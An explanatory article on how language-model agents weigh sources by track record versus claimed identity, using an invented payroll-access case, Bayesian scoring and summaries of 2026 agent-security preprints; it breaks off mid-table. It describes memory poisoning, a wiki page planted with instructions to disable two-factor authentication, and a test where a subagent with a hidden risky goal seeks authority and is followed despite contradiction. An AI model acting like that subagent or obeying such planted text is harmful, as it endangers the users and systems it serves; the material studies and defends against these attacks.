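# Trusting an AI Agent's Sources: Track Record, Claimed Identity and the Limits of Self-Grading

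## What a source's standing is and how an agent uses it

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions as well as write text. The model has learned from large bodies of text to produce more text. In a chatbot, that text goes to a person, who decides what to do with it, while in an agent, some of it goes to other software as commands, and the results come back to the model as text. A tool is any program the model can call in this way, such as a search engine, a calendar or a database. The model continues calling tools and reading the results until it produces a final answer or action.

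*The Synthetic Web* (2026) tests agents on an artificial internet. The model gets a question and two tools. One takes a search phrase and returns up to ten results, each with a title, a snippet, a web domain and an article number. The other takes an article number and returns the full text. The model may use the tools for up to a hundred rounds, and then has to give an answer with a confidence between 0 and 100. The model is told that some sources are unreliable, but the search results don't show how often a domain has been right before, so it has to judge a source by its name, the article's text and what other articles contain.

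Most working agents read from more places than this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, lists retrieved documents, tool outputs, items from memory and messages from other agents among the materials of a single run. A source is anything an agent takes claims from, whether a page, a tool, a person, another agent or the agent's own stored notes.

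A language model by itself carries nothing over from one task to the next, so developers add a memory store, a collection of notes that the agent saves and retrieves later. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), another survey, lists as one main motive the hope of reducing fabricated answers by tying the model's output to facts it can look up. But a stored note is still only a claim. Wang and colleagues point out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it, and that a tool's output can sway a decision without justifying it. An agent therefore needs a way to match each source's influence to how much trust the source deserves.

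### A request for access

Take an agent that handles access requests in a mid-sized company. A contractor named Ruiz asks to open the payroll folder. By company rule, only people on the current payroll project may use the folder. The payroll manager grants each permission by entering it in the access register, the database that the file system consults before it opens anything. In routine cases the agent may write to the register on the manager's behalf. This morning the register has no entry for Ruiz, and the agent has three other sources:

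- A page on the company wiki, with the heading "Official Access List", includes Ruiz's name. Any employee can edit the wiki, and nobody has kept count of the page's past errors.
- A colleague's agent, which looks after project schedules, reports that Ruiz has left the payroll project. It has sent such messages for two years, and the company has a log that matches them with what turned out to be the case.
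- The office agent's own memory store holds a note from last month: "Ruiz cleared for payroll." The note does not record where this came from.

The case is invented, but similar ones appear in the literature. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's AI models should behave, describes a user who sends the model to an internal wiki page for new security procedures. An attacker has altered the page to include instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. The model is supposed to stop and ask the user to confirm. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), a preprint on agent memory, builds a test around the false statement that someone named Alice is an administrator, when her actual clearance is viewer.

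Even an honest note can become out of date. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) calls this danger "stale-but-confident". For example, a note about where a piece of code sits becomes false when somebody reorganises the code, but its wording stays just as confident. The paper recommends treating a retrieved note as a hypothesis until the agent has checked it against the current state of things. Ruiz's clearance is the kind of fact that can change from one month to the next.

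### Standing as a number

Standing is the weight that an agent gives a source's claims on a given kind of question. It can be expressed as the probability that such a claim is right. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) used nearly this definition to rate web pages at Google. They defined a web source's accuracy as the probability that the value it gives for a fact is correct, counting only facts for which it gives a value, so a page that covers few facts can still score well if it gets them right. They also separated accuracy from popularity. Most of the gossip sites on one list they cite had high PageRank scores, which are based on links between pages, though few people would call those sites reliable.

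What the number does for an agent follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, explain it with a pregnancy test. One counts how often the test comes out positive for women who are pregnant and how often for women who are not, and the ratio of the two rates measures how much a positive result is worth. The same goes for testimony. In the form of odds, with $h$ for the claim and $e$ for the event that the source makes it:

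$$\frac{P(h\mid e)}{P(\neg h\mid e)}=\frac{P(h)}{P(\neg h)}\times\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \neg h)}$$

Suppose that before the office agent reads the message from the colleague's agent, it puts the chance that Ruiz has left the project at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose too that the sender is equally accurate whether or not someone has left. If it is right 90% of the time, it reports a departure in 90% of the cases where someone has left and 10% of the cases where no one has. The ratio is 9, so the odds become 9 to 4 and the probability that Ruiz has left rises to 69%. If the sender is right 55% of the time, the ratio is 55 to 45, or about 1.2, so the odds become 11 to 36 and the probability rises only to 23%. It would take eleven independent sources with 55% accuracy, all reporting the departure, to match one source with 90% accuracy.

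However, a single accuracy percentage can mislead. If 80% of the contractors the agent asks about are still on their projects, a source that always answered "still there" would be right 80% of the time. Its answer about Ruiz would carry no information, because it would be the same whether or not Ruiz had left. Hahn and colleagues assume that a source is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, and report that this does not seem to limit the generality of their results. The assumption is less safe in an office where nearly every request is proper, since a source that approves everything would still have a high accuracy percentage. There the agent should track separately how often the source approves improper requests and how often it rejects proper ones.

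How much a source's accuracy counts also depends on the number of possible answers. In the simplest model that Dong and colleagues discuss, a source that errs is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers. Suppose a source is right 55% of the time about which of ten departments employs Ruiz. It would name each wrong department only 5% of the time, so it is eleven times as likely to name a given department if Ruiz works there as if Ruiz works elsewhere. An accuracy of 55% is therefore respectable here, although it would be poor on a yes-or-no question.

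*BaRe-Mem*, a preprint by Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), shows how an agent can use estimates of its advisers' reliability. The system starts each adviser's estimate at one half and updates it as outcomes are verified, taking the type of question into account. It keeps the same kind of estimate for the model's own unaided answers. The model then gives less weight to advisers with low estimates, and ignores all of them when it would probably do better alone.

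To test this, they replaced a growing share of the advisers' answers with fluent wrong ones. On the harder set of questions, one model, Qwen3-14B, scored 66.5% alone. When it read the advisers' answers without reliability estimates, it scored 69.8% with no answers replaced and 50.6% with all of them replaced. With the estimates, it scored 76.1% with none replaced and 68.6% with all replaced, and the share of questions on which it consulted its advisers fell from 90% to 21%. A version that weighted the advisers but had to consult them on every question eventually scored below the model working alone. An agent therefore needs to know how reliable each adviser is, not just which one is best, because all of them may be bad. Reliability is harder to measure in an office, because benchmark questions come with known answers, while somebody has to find out whether Ruiz really left.

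### Four questions about one message

Standing answers only one of four questions that are easy to run together:

1. Who is speaking?
2. May the speaker decide the matter?
3. Is the speaker usually right about this kind of thing?
4. Is this particular claim right?

Computer security has long separated the question of who is speaking from the question of who may decide. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1992) treats authentication as finding out who made a statement, and authorization as deciding whether to trust that party on that statement. *Calculi for Access Control*, a later set of slides by Abadi, gives an example in which B has authority over the deletion of file 1 and has declared that A speaks for B. A then says that files 1 and 2 may both be deleted. The rules authorize the deletion of file 1 but not file 2, because nobody in the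 chain had authority over file 2. The colleague's agent is in A's position. Even if its messages are genuine, they can authorize only what the colleague has the power to authorize.

The heading "Official Access List" is weak evidence of who issued the list. It is a claimed identity, something a source displays about what it is, whether or not anyone has checked. A valid cryptographic signature from the IT department would turn it into an authenticated identity. The agent would then know whose list it was reading, but not how often that department lets its lists go out of date.

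A surprising report is less likely to be right than the source's usual accuracy suggests. In the odds calculation, the surprising report that Ruiz had left came from a source that is right 90% of the time, yet a 31% chance remained that Ruiz had not left. Such a report can also lower the estimate of the source's reliability. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes two models in which a source's reliability sets the weight of its message, and the message in turn changes the estimate of the source's reliability, so a person who announces that the Earth is flat loses some credibility.

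This is sensible up to a point, but it judges sources against the listener's own opinion. Hahn and colleagues simulated agents that re-rated their sources in this way and agents that trusted every source at a fixed 66%. The two groups ended up about equally accurate. Among agents that did not communicate with each other, only the re-rating ones split into camps that were nearly certain of opposite answers. The office agent runs the same risk. If it believes its own note about Ruiz, it will trust the colleague's agent less because of the message that should have corrected the note.

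### Reliability and authority

When the payroll manager enters Ruiz in the access register, the entry creates most of Ruiz's permission to open the folder. A weather report, by contrast, only describes the weather, and it is wrong if it reports rain and the sky stays dry. The rest of Ruiz's permission comes from the company's rules. If a clerk with no right to grant access types Ruiz's name into the register, the folder will open, but the company will call the entry a mistake and remove it.

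Reliability and authority can each exist without the other. Someone in the payroll office may predict the manager's decisions correctly 99 times in 100, but her saying that Ruiz has access does not grant it. The manager may be bad at remembering who works on what, but his entry in the register still counts. An agent that mistakes authority for reliability will believe the manager about project schedules. The opposite mistake is worse in an access system, because a source could then grant permissions merely because it had been right for two years.

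The logic of Abadi and colleagues does not distinguish a statement that makes something true from one that merely tracks whether it is true. They write "A controls s" for the rule that if A says s, then s holds. Here s can be a command, such as that a file should be deleted, or a fact, such as what somebody's encryption key is. This one rule may be enough for a server that must either obey or refuse, but it cannot represent a source that is right 90% of the time.

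The published rules for current models distinguish authority from reliability more clearly. OpenAI ranks instructions by where they come from, and gives tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages no authority by default. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has its model treat instructions inside documents, search results and the output of subordinate agents as information. It also says the model may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should doubt a low-quality website. A page can therefore deserve belief even if it has no authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on agents that hand work to other agents, also separates the transfer of authority from the calibration of trust, which means matching trust to real capability.

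The difference also limits what a track record can settle. A track record lists a source's past claims with their outcomes, and an outcome is what turned out to be the case, established without relying on the source being judged. This is straightforward for the colleague's agent, because Ruiz either left the project or did not. It is partly circular for the register, because the register is where one would look to learn who has permission. An auditor can find typing errors by comparing its entries with the manager's signed decisions, but the register's power to grant access does not come from the accuracy of its entries.

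### Two theses

The first thesis is that a source's standing should come from outcomes rather than claimed identity. It applies to what a source reports, not to who may grant permissions. On this view, the colleague's agent, with two years of checked statements, outweighs the page whose only support is a heading marked "official". Hahn and colleagues call this an outcome-based strategy and note that it underlies the certification of medical tests. They also say that it fails when a source has no track record, as with a trial witness who may speak only once, about one event. The thesis is weakest where outcomes are rare or late, and where an agent cannot tell whether the current speaker is the one who earned the record.

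The second thesis is that an agent cannot be the final judge of its own reliability. The system that Feng and colleagues built does estimate the model's own accuracy, but it draws on verified answers from outside the model to do so. The office agent has only last month's note and its present impression that the note looks sound. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recommends treating a first-hand observation differently from a claim that an untrusted agent passed on. The note does not record whether its content was observed first-hand or passed on, and the same agent that left this out is now deciding how far to believe the note. Evidence against the thesis would be an agent that could, without outside help, tell its good notes from its bad ones about as well as an independent checker can.

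## What a claimed identity can and cannot establish

Suppose the message about Ruiz arrives with a valid digital signature from the colleague's agent. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The office agent now knows that the message came from the holder of that key and that nobody altered it on the way. To get from there to believing that Ruiz has left the project, it needs three steps:

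1. The label is genuine, so the message really comes from the party it names.
2. That party is reliable on questions of this kind.
3. So this particular claim is reliable.

The signature proves only the first step. Without it, anyone could send a message under the name of the colleague's agent. The second step fails if the sender is genuine but often wrong, or reliable only on other subjects. An agent that keeps project schedules may be unreliable on payroll clearances. The third step can fail even when the first two hold, because reliability is an average over many claims. The colleague's agent may be right 90% of the time and still have read an old calendar this morning, or have copied a sentence from an email without checking it, and the signature would cover that sentence too.

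A little arithmetic shows how much the first step is worth. Let $g$ be the probability that the label is genuine, $a$ the accuracy of the real sender on this kind of question, and $b$ the accuracy of whoever would be behind a false label. Before the agent considers how surprising the claim is, the chance that it is right is

$$P(\text{right})=g\,a+(1-g)\,b$$

Suppose the office agent is 80% sure that a message's label names its real sender, and an impostor would be right 10% of the time. If the real sender is right 90% of the time, the message has a 74% chance of being right, and a valid signature raises that to about 90%. If the real sender is right 55% of the time, a signature raises the chance from 46% to 55%, which is little better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. A signature helps a lot where forgery is likely, but it can never raise the estimate above the real sender's accuracy.

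Designers of conventional software could often ignore the gap between the first step and the other two. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, describe how security engineers long used authorization as a stand-in for trust. They expected a program to behave predictably once a system had authenticated it and given it permissions. A language-model agent is less predictable because its behaviour depends on what it has just read. With the same identity and permissions, an agent that is allowed to read email may summarise meeting notes or, after reading a hostile message, extract password-reset links.

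Shi and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether the agent will stay within a fixed set of permissions. This rules out a perfect checker for all agents, though not a useful checker for a particular one. They propose that systems reassess trust at each action. The system would multiply a score for the quality of the agent's information by a score for its plan, then divide the product by the risk of the action. The resulting ratio can be only as good as the two trust scores. The system would allow an action with a high ratio, block one with a low ratio, and refer anything in between to a person.

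### Scores that come from identity

Some recent systems base trust scores directly on identity. *MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026), a preprint, describes a filter that examines each note before an agent stores it, then accepts it, quarantines it or sends it to a person for review. Each sender's trust level $T$ is 0 for an unverified outsider, 0.5 for a verified outsider or an unverified insider, and 1.0 for a verified insider. The sender's past accuracy does not affect $T$.

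The filter then computes a risk score and quarantines the note if the score reaches 0.70:

$$R=0.25(1-T)+0.30\,r+0.20\,A+0.15\,D+0.10\,S$$

$r$ measures how dangerous the text looks, and $S$ is the share of the company's systems that the note could affect. $A$ is the share of those affected systems, weighted by importance, that the sender has no permission for. $D$ is the damage the filter projects. All four run from 0 to 1. The formula for $D$ contains the factor $1-T$, so for a verified insider both $D$ and the first term are zero. The other three terms add up to at most 0.60, so no note from a verified insider can reach the threshold, whatever it contains.

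Roy and Basu intend this, and their filter sends an insider's dangerous notes to a person instead. It quarantines every note from an unverified outsider, whatever its content. They tested the filter on scenarios written by GPT-4, using four methods of classifying the text. It caught every outside attack with all four, as that rule guarantees. They then replayed all 1,000 scenarios as if a single verified insider had sent them, and the filter quarantined none of the attacks.

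The outcome then depends on which notes reach the reviewer. When the insider had full permissions, the best classifier sent a human reviewer 91% of the notes that needed review, while the worst sent 2.7% and accepted the rest.

Roy and Basu also wrote ten pairs of requests with similar wording but different correct decisions. In one pair, an authenticated engineer asks the agent to remember a new rating of how critical a server is, and only one version has the server owner's approval attached. No classifier got both requests right in more than three pairs. The filter could establish who the engineer was, but its classifiers mostly failed to identify whether the engineer was entitled to make the change.

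*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026), also a preprint, describes a second filter, which protects the memory of an office assistant that reads email and calendars. A language model scores each item's origin according to a fixed guide: 1.0 for the user's own statements, 0.8 for internal messages, 0.5 for a client's, 0.2 for an untrusted sender's and 0.0 if the origin is unknown. The strictest version of the filter lowers the score to 0.3 for a client and 0.0 for an untrusted sender.

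The middle version of the filter multiplies a score for the type of content by one minus the origin score, and rejects the item if the product is 0.6 or more. An instruction has the highest type score, 1.0, so an instruction in an internal email gets 1.0 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2 and passes. A client's instruction gets 0.5 and also passes. With the scores in the guide, this test can reject only items from untrusted or unknown senders. But Torres and colleagues include hostile employees, contractors and business partners among the attackers they want to stop.

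The strictest version also tests whether the content could change the agent's behaviour harmfully, and rejects anything that fails, whoever sent it. With three of the four language models tested, this version admitted an average of 15% of the attack notes. The middle version admitted at least 70% with two of those three. With the fourth model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, the strictest version admitted 77%. The strictest version differs from the middle one in several ways, so the results don't show how much the source scores contributed. Torres and colleagues say they chose the weights in their equations intuitively.

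Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, keeps identity and conduct further apart. This is an internet draft, a working document for a possible technical specification. It dates from May 2026, describes itself as early work with several placeholders, and expires on 13 November 2026. It sorts agents that use AGTP, a proposed protocol, into three tiers:

- Tier 1 agents have verified identities. The party registering the agent proves control of a web domain, or the registrar enters the agent in a public log, or the party proves control of both a domain and a blockchain address. These agents are eligible for every kind of permission, including financial transactions.
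- Tier 2 agents only assert which organisation they belong to. They carry a warning and, without a further certificate, may do no more than query documents and stored knowledge.
- Tier 3 agents are experimental, and the draft bars them from production systems.

Each agent also has a trust score between 0 and 1 for its behaviour. Hood insists that this score should not be confused with verification, giving examples of a verified agent that scores 0.30 and an unverified one that scores 0.85. This is the difference between the first and second steps of the inference.

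The separation is incomplete, however, because one listed ingredient of the trust score is provenance, which includes how the agent's identity was verified. Someone who uses both numbers may therefore count identity twice. The behavioural ingredient covers things such as whether the agent stays within its permissions and budgets and escalates decisions correctly. It doesn't cover whether the agent's statements turned out to be true, although the score's issuer may add other measures. The colleague's agent could therefore earn a high score by respecting its limits, even if it isn't usually right about departures.

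### What labels do to an agent's choices

The preprint *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrustFork, a test of how far agents rely on labels. In each task, an orchestrator model divides work among four subagent models and combines their results. It cannot change any files itself. It sees an identity displayed for each subagent and decides which ones to consult, which should check the work, whose advice to follow and which may make changes.

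One of the four subagents has a private, risky goal. It may ignore dangers, pursue the aim of an attack hidden in the task, or try to gain authority. The other three work for the user. The dangers come from 30 scenarios, which involve threats like a malicious add-on, a web page with planted instructions or a false note in memory. Each scenario has 63 versions, for a total of 1,890 tasks.

The versions differ in the risky goal, the number of subagents the orchestrator must consult, and what the list displays. The list may hide the subagents' identities, or it may show each one's model name, its tier (a top model or a cheaper one), or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. Any of these labels may be true or false. A false label changes what the orchestrator sees but not the model the subagent runs on.

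Mao and colleagues ran the tasks on 16 systems, each pairing one of eight orchestrator models with one of three harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model, carries its messages and enforces its permissions. Of 30,240 attempts, 27,826 were valid, meaning the orchestrator consulted the required subagents. Another language model judged the runs, and on a sample of 96 it agreed with human experts 92.7% of the time about whether the risky subagent had kept control despite contrary evidence.

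In one run, the user asks for more disk space and suggests using an installed cache cleaner, whose script deletes every cache directory. The family labels are reversed, so a subagent from another family is displayed as one of the orchestrator's own. The orchestrator lets that subagent run the script, while the real family member only inspects it. Another subagent checks the work after the deletion, and the task still ends as a success.

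The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. Reversing the labels had a smaller effect on execution, which the risky response governed in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. These figures come from the eight systems that ran under one harness, OpenCode.

Some of the difference may come from the models rather than the labels. Seven displays, three goals and three consultation rules already make 63 combinations, so a scenario cannot repeat each combination with all four of the test's model line-ups. In the paired examples that Mao and colleagues print, the line-up changes along with the label, whereas a cleaner test would change only the label.

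The test's central measure is how often the orchestrator still followed the risky advice, or let the risky subagent act, when another subagent contradicted it. The rate averaged 72.0% across the 16 systems and ranged from 48.0% to 100.0%. Because it pools runs with true, false and hidden labels, it shows how hard it is to take authority back once an agent has given it, rather than how much the labels contributed. Under OpenCode, contradicting evidence was missing from 73.2% of tasks when the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult, and from 48.8% when it had to consult all four.

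A low final harm score can hide this problem. Under OpenCode, the orchestrator Kimi-K3 had the lowest score for final harm, 12.6 out of 100, yet the risky advice persisted despite contradiction in 92.0% of its cases. Across the OpenCode systems, when the orchestrator consulted everyone and one response recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

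Risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when a correction arrived before the first action, and in 56.5% when it arrived afterwards. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from the same model family, compared with 3.3% after one from another family. Mao and colleagues did not assign corrections to families at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap between families.

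They then tried three defences with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. The first hid the labels. The second, attestation, kept the labels and added proof that they were genuine. The third required a check before any subagent changed files. The table gives the final-harm scores, where lower is better.

| Harness | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels attested | Check before action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
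| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Attestation raised final harm under all three harnesses, though the rise under OpenClaw was only 0.2 points and could easily be chance. Mao and colleagues attribute the result to attestation keeping the label and making it more credible. On this reading, proof of the first step made the orchestrator too ready to assume the second. The danger came from the subagent's private goal, and proving which model the subagent runs on does not reveal that goal. Under Pi, however, attestation improved six of the eight measures, including how well the orchestrator noticed risks.

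Hiding the labels had the most consistent benefits. It improved results in 20 of the 24 combinations of harness and measure, but lowered final harm only under OpenClaw. The check before action helped on most measures under OpenCode and Pi, though under OpenCode it raised the time per task from 153 to 341 seconds. Under OpenClaw it made six of the eight measures worse. The orchestrator received a safer response in only 20.0% of tasks under that harness, which often limited what the check could achieve.

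### Preferences for familiar names

A model can give a source's name too much weight even when the name is accurate. In a preprint, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models from six providers pairs of items with the same meaning but different source names. The models had to pick the news story with higher journalistic standards, the better research paper or the more reliable seller. Because the content was equivalent and the order was balanced, a consistent choice showed a preference for the name. Larger models tended to have stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed on which sources were better.

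Some of these preferences make sense, because the weight the models gave a name depended on the subject, as it should. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but 19% for papers on computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer BestBuy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

Other preferences are harder to defend. Models reacted differently to a source's age than to its founding year, though both convey the same information. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% under its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit this sensitivity to how a name looks.

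They also used real news about 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. Swapping the outlets' names among the articles noticeably changed which ones the models chose. The models chose right-leaning stories more often when they appeared under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference, and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

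In a real search, however, different sites offer different things. In another preprint, *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agent models, several of them newer, 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. The agents searched the live web and chose from lists of up to ten results. A separate model, which could not see the sources, judged which requirements each result met. The researchers compared results from different sites only when both met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position. All 12 models preferred some sites and avoided others in all three areas.

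Next they paired results where one met exactly one more requirement than the other, and counted the cases in which the agent chose just one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, agents typically chose the worse result 68% of the time. They chose the worse result 2% of the time when the sites were swapped, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

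These numbers alone don't prove that the names caused the choices, because a preferred site's results may be better in ways that the list of requirements missed. So Song and colleagues hid the site names and addresses, then measured the effect of restoring them. Restoring them raised the preference scores of preferred sites by 5.8 percentage points on average and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. They also swapped the names of two results without changing the text. Agents chose the same text more often under the preferred name with every model and in every area, by between 2.5 and 64.7 points. The names clearly affect choices on their own, though other differences between the results probably explain some of the preference seen in live search.

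A further experiment shows how such a preference can arise in training. Song and colleagues made up pairs of shop names and trained three small models to choose the better of two products. When one shop sold the better product 80% of the time in training, the models later chose its product in 70% to 75% of tests where the two products were equally good. When that rate was 20%, they chose its product in 24% to 29% of tests, and when it was 50%, they showed almost no preference.

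The models had in effect learned a track record, because the shop's name predicted quality during training. But they kept relying on the name when the product descriptions showed that the two products were equally good. A preference learned this way also comes without a list of the cases behind it, so a user cannot see how many purchases it rests on or whether the shop has since got worse.

Agents also use names to fill gaps in the evidence. When a request set a price limit but the product text gave no price, agents justified choosing a preferred retailer by saying that it was usually cheap. When Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both products, the five models they tested chose the preferred retailer less often, by between 2.8 and 28.3 points. Telling the models that the retailer's address had nothing to do with price hardly changed their choices. Telling them that the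 other retailer was usually cheap reduced their choice of the preferred retailer by 7.4 to 22.5 points, but this replaces one assumption about a name with another, so it is better to supply the missing fact when somebody can find it.

### What identity is good for

When nobody can find the missing fact, a guess from the name may be the best an agent can do. For example, when a new supplier's agent sends its first message, the office agent has no record to consult. Hood recommends a starting score between 0.40 and 0.60 for new agents. The kind of sender can justify a different starting score, because it roughly summarizes how similar senders have behaved. A stranger who asks an agent to ignore security alerts is more likely to be an attacker than a member of the company's own security staff who makes the same request.

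Such an estimate should change as outcomes arrive, but the scores of Roy and Basu and of Torres and colleagues are fixed. Under Roy and Basu's scheme, a verified employee whose notes have been wrong ten times still has a trust level of 1.0, and a partner company that has been right for two years still has 0.5. These numbers are reasonable guesses about strangers, but the filters keep using them even after many messages from the same sender.

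Identity also makes someone answerable for a claim. If the message about Ruiz turns out to be false, the company can use the signature to find the sender, ask what went wrong and, if necessary, withdraw the sender's access. This gives senders a reason to be careful. A track record also requires a lasting identity. In the scheme that Hood describes, the issuer signs an agent's trust score together with the time it was calculated, so nobody can alter the score or pass off an old one as new. But a signature identifies only the key that was used. Roy and Basu count stolen accounts among the threats, and when an account is stolen, the person named on the message may have done nothing wrong.

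The strongest case for checking identity is that only certain people may make certain decisions. If only the payroll manager may grant access, the system needs authentication to tell reliably who is acting. Authentication has to apply to the decision itself, because a stored note of the manager's approval is not his approval. Authentication can also limit the damage from a source that turns out to be bad. For example, an agent in Hood's second tier can give a wrong answer about a document, but it has no permission to make a payment.

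These uses of identity don't require the model to see the name while it judges a claim. When TrustFork hid the labels, the harness still kept track of which model was behind each letter and enforced permissions. In an office system, the software could likewise check the signature on the message about Ruiz and refuse any change to the register that lacked the payroll manager's authority. It would then show the model the message and the sender's past results on similar questions, without the sender's name. Where there are no past results, hiding the name removes useful evidence, such as the name of a leading medical journal on a new medical paper. The name would add much less for the colleague's agent, whose reports the company has checked for two years.

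## How a record of outcomes becomes a weight

Suppose the company's log shows 20 reports from the colleague's agent about who has left a project, 18 of them right and 2 wrong. Dividing the number of correct reports by the total gives an estimated accuracy of 90%. The same method gives 100% to a source that has made one report and been right, so an agent using it would trust that source more than the colleague's agent, even if that report was a lucky guess. The method also gives no estimate for a new source, because it would divide zero by zero.

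Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed a better score for online commerce in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002). For a source with $r$ right claims and $w$ wrong ones, it is

$$\text{score}=\frac{r+1}{r+w+2}$$

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Treat the source's accuracy $p$ as an unknown number between 0 and 1, and suppose at first that every value is equally likely. If the claims are independent, a source with accuracy $p$ produces a particular sequence of $r$ right and $w$ wrong claims with probability $p^r(1-p)^w$. Bayes' rule then makes each value of $p$ likely in proportion to that product, which gives a curve called the beta distribution. The chance that the next claim is right is the average of $p$ over the curve:

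$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,r+1}(1-p)^w\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,r}(1-p)^w\,dp}=\frac{r+1}{r+w+2}$$

The last step uses the standard result that $\int_0^1 p^a(1-p)^b\,dp$ equals $a!\,b!/(a+b+1)!$. In effect, the formula adds one imaginary right claim and one imaginary wrong claim to every record. A new source gets 1/2. The colleague's agent gets 19/22, or about 0.86. A source with a single success gets 2/3, or about 0.67, so it now ranks below the colleague's agent.

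A company can choose other imaginary claims to set a starting score based on identity, which later outcomes can outweigh. If it expects verified employees to be right 80% of the time, it could start each of them with eight right claims and two wrong ones. An employee who then got ten claims wrong and none right would fall from 0.8 to 8/20, or 0.4.

The agent then turns each source's score into a weight. If the question is yes-or-no and the sources are independent and equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, Bayes' rule gives a source with score $a$ the weight $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. The agent starts with the log of its prior odds of yes, adds the weights of sources that answer yes, and subtracts the weights of those that answer no. With natural logarithms, the colleague's agent gets a weight of 1.85, the source with one success gets 0.69, and the new source gets 0. It would take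 three sources with one success each to outweigh the colleague's agent.

### What to keep beside the score

The score doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A source with 199 right claims and 99 wrong ones scores 200/300, or 0.67, the same as a source with one right claim and no wrong ones. One more error would lower the first source's score to 0.66 and the second's to 0.5. For the source with one claim, the beta curve gives a 25% chance that its true accuracy is below one half. For the source with the long record, that chance is negligible, and its true accuracy is almost certainly between 0.6 and 0.75.

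The two sources deserve the same weight in a single vote, but the agent should check a few more claims from the source with the short record, because the results could change its score a great deal. The agent might also require a minimum number of checked claims before it lets any source influence a high-stakes action. It can't do either if it has stored only the score of 0.67, so it should store the two counts and calculate the score when needed.

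A single pair of counts can also hide differences between subjects. Suppose the colleague's agent has been right in 90 of 100 reports about schedules and in 2 of 10 about payroll clearances. The combined record gives 93/112, or 0.83. Separate records give 0.89 for schedules and 0.25 for clearances. An agent that used the combined score to judge a report about clearances would trust a source that is usually wrong about them.

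A language model's rank can vary widely between subjects. The preprint *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven models on three kinds of task. Kimi came first in competition mathematics but sixth in both programming and recognising emotions in text. Qwen-Max came first in programming and emotions but fourth in mathematics. Someone who chose a mathematics adviser by its programming record would therefore have picked Qwen-Max over Kimi.

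Separate records for each subject contain fewer claims, so they take longer to become informative. A reasonable compromise is to start a source's record in a new subject from its score in related subjects, treating that score as if it came from only a few claims. The agent would rely mostly on the score from related subjects at first, and more on the new record as outcomes arrive.

The formula also assumes that a source's accuracy never changes. A source with 100 successes and no errors scores 0.99. If a software update then makes it wrong every time, its score will take 100 errors to fall back to 0.5. To react faster, a system can give old evidence less weight by multiplying both counts by a number between 0 and 1 before it adds each new outcome.

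Suppose that number is 0.9. An outcome then counts for 0.9 after one further claim, 0.81 after two and about 0.35 after ten. The two counts together cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. After a long run of successes, the score levels off at 11/12, or about 0.92, and seven errors in a row then lower it to below 0.5.

The faster reaction makes the score less stable. Without fading, a source that is steadily right 90% of the time scores close to 0.90 after 1,000 claims, and three errors in a row hardly change that. With fading at 0.9, its score averages 0.83 however long the record grows, because the two imaginary claims never lose their influence. Three errors in a row then lower the score from 0.83 to 0.63, even though the source has not changed. Slow fading suits a reference work that changes little from year to year, while a source whose software or staff changes often is better scored with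 fast fading.

### Multiplicative weights

The reliability of a beta score depends on its assumptions, including that a source's errors are independent of each other. Another method, multiplicative weights, doesn't need these assumptions. It aims to keep the agent's total number of mistakes not much higher than that of the best source, whichever source that turns out to be, without estimating how accurate each source is. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth analysed the version described here in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1994).

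Every source starts with a weight of 1. For each yes-or-no question, the agent adds up the weights of the sources behind each answer and chooses the answer with the larger total. When it learns the outcome, it halves the weight of every source that was wrong and leaves the other weights unchanged. The table shows three sources over five questions about whether a contractor is still on a project. Each cell gives the source's weight before the question and whether its answer was right.

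| Round | Colleague's agent | Wiki page | Old notes | Weight behind right answer | Weight behind wrong answer | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, right | 1, wrong | 1, wrong | 1 | 2 | wrong |
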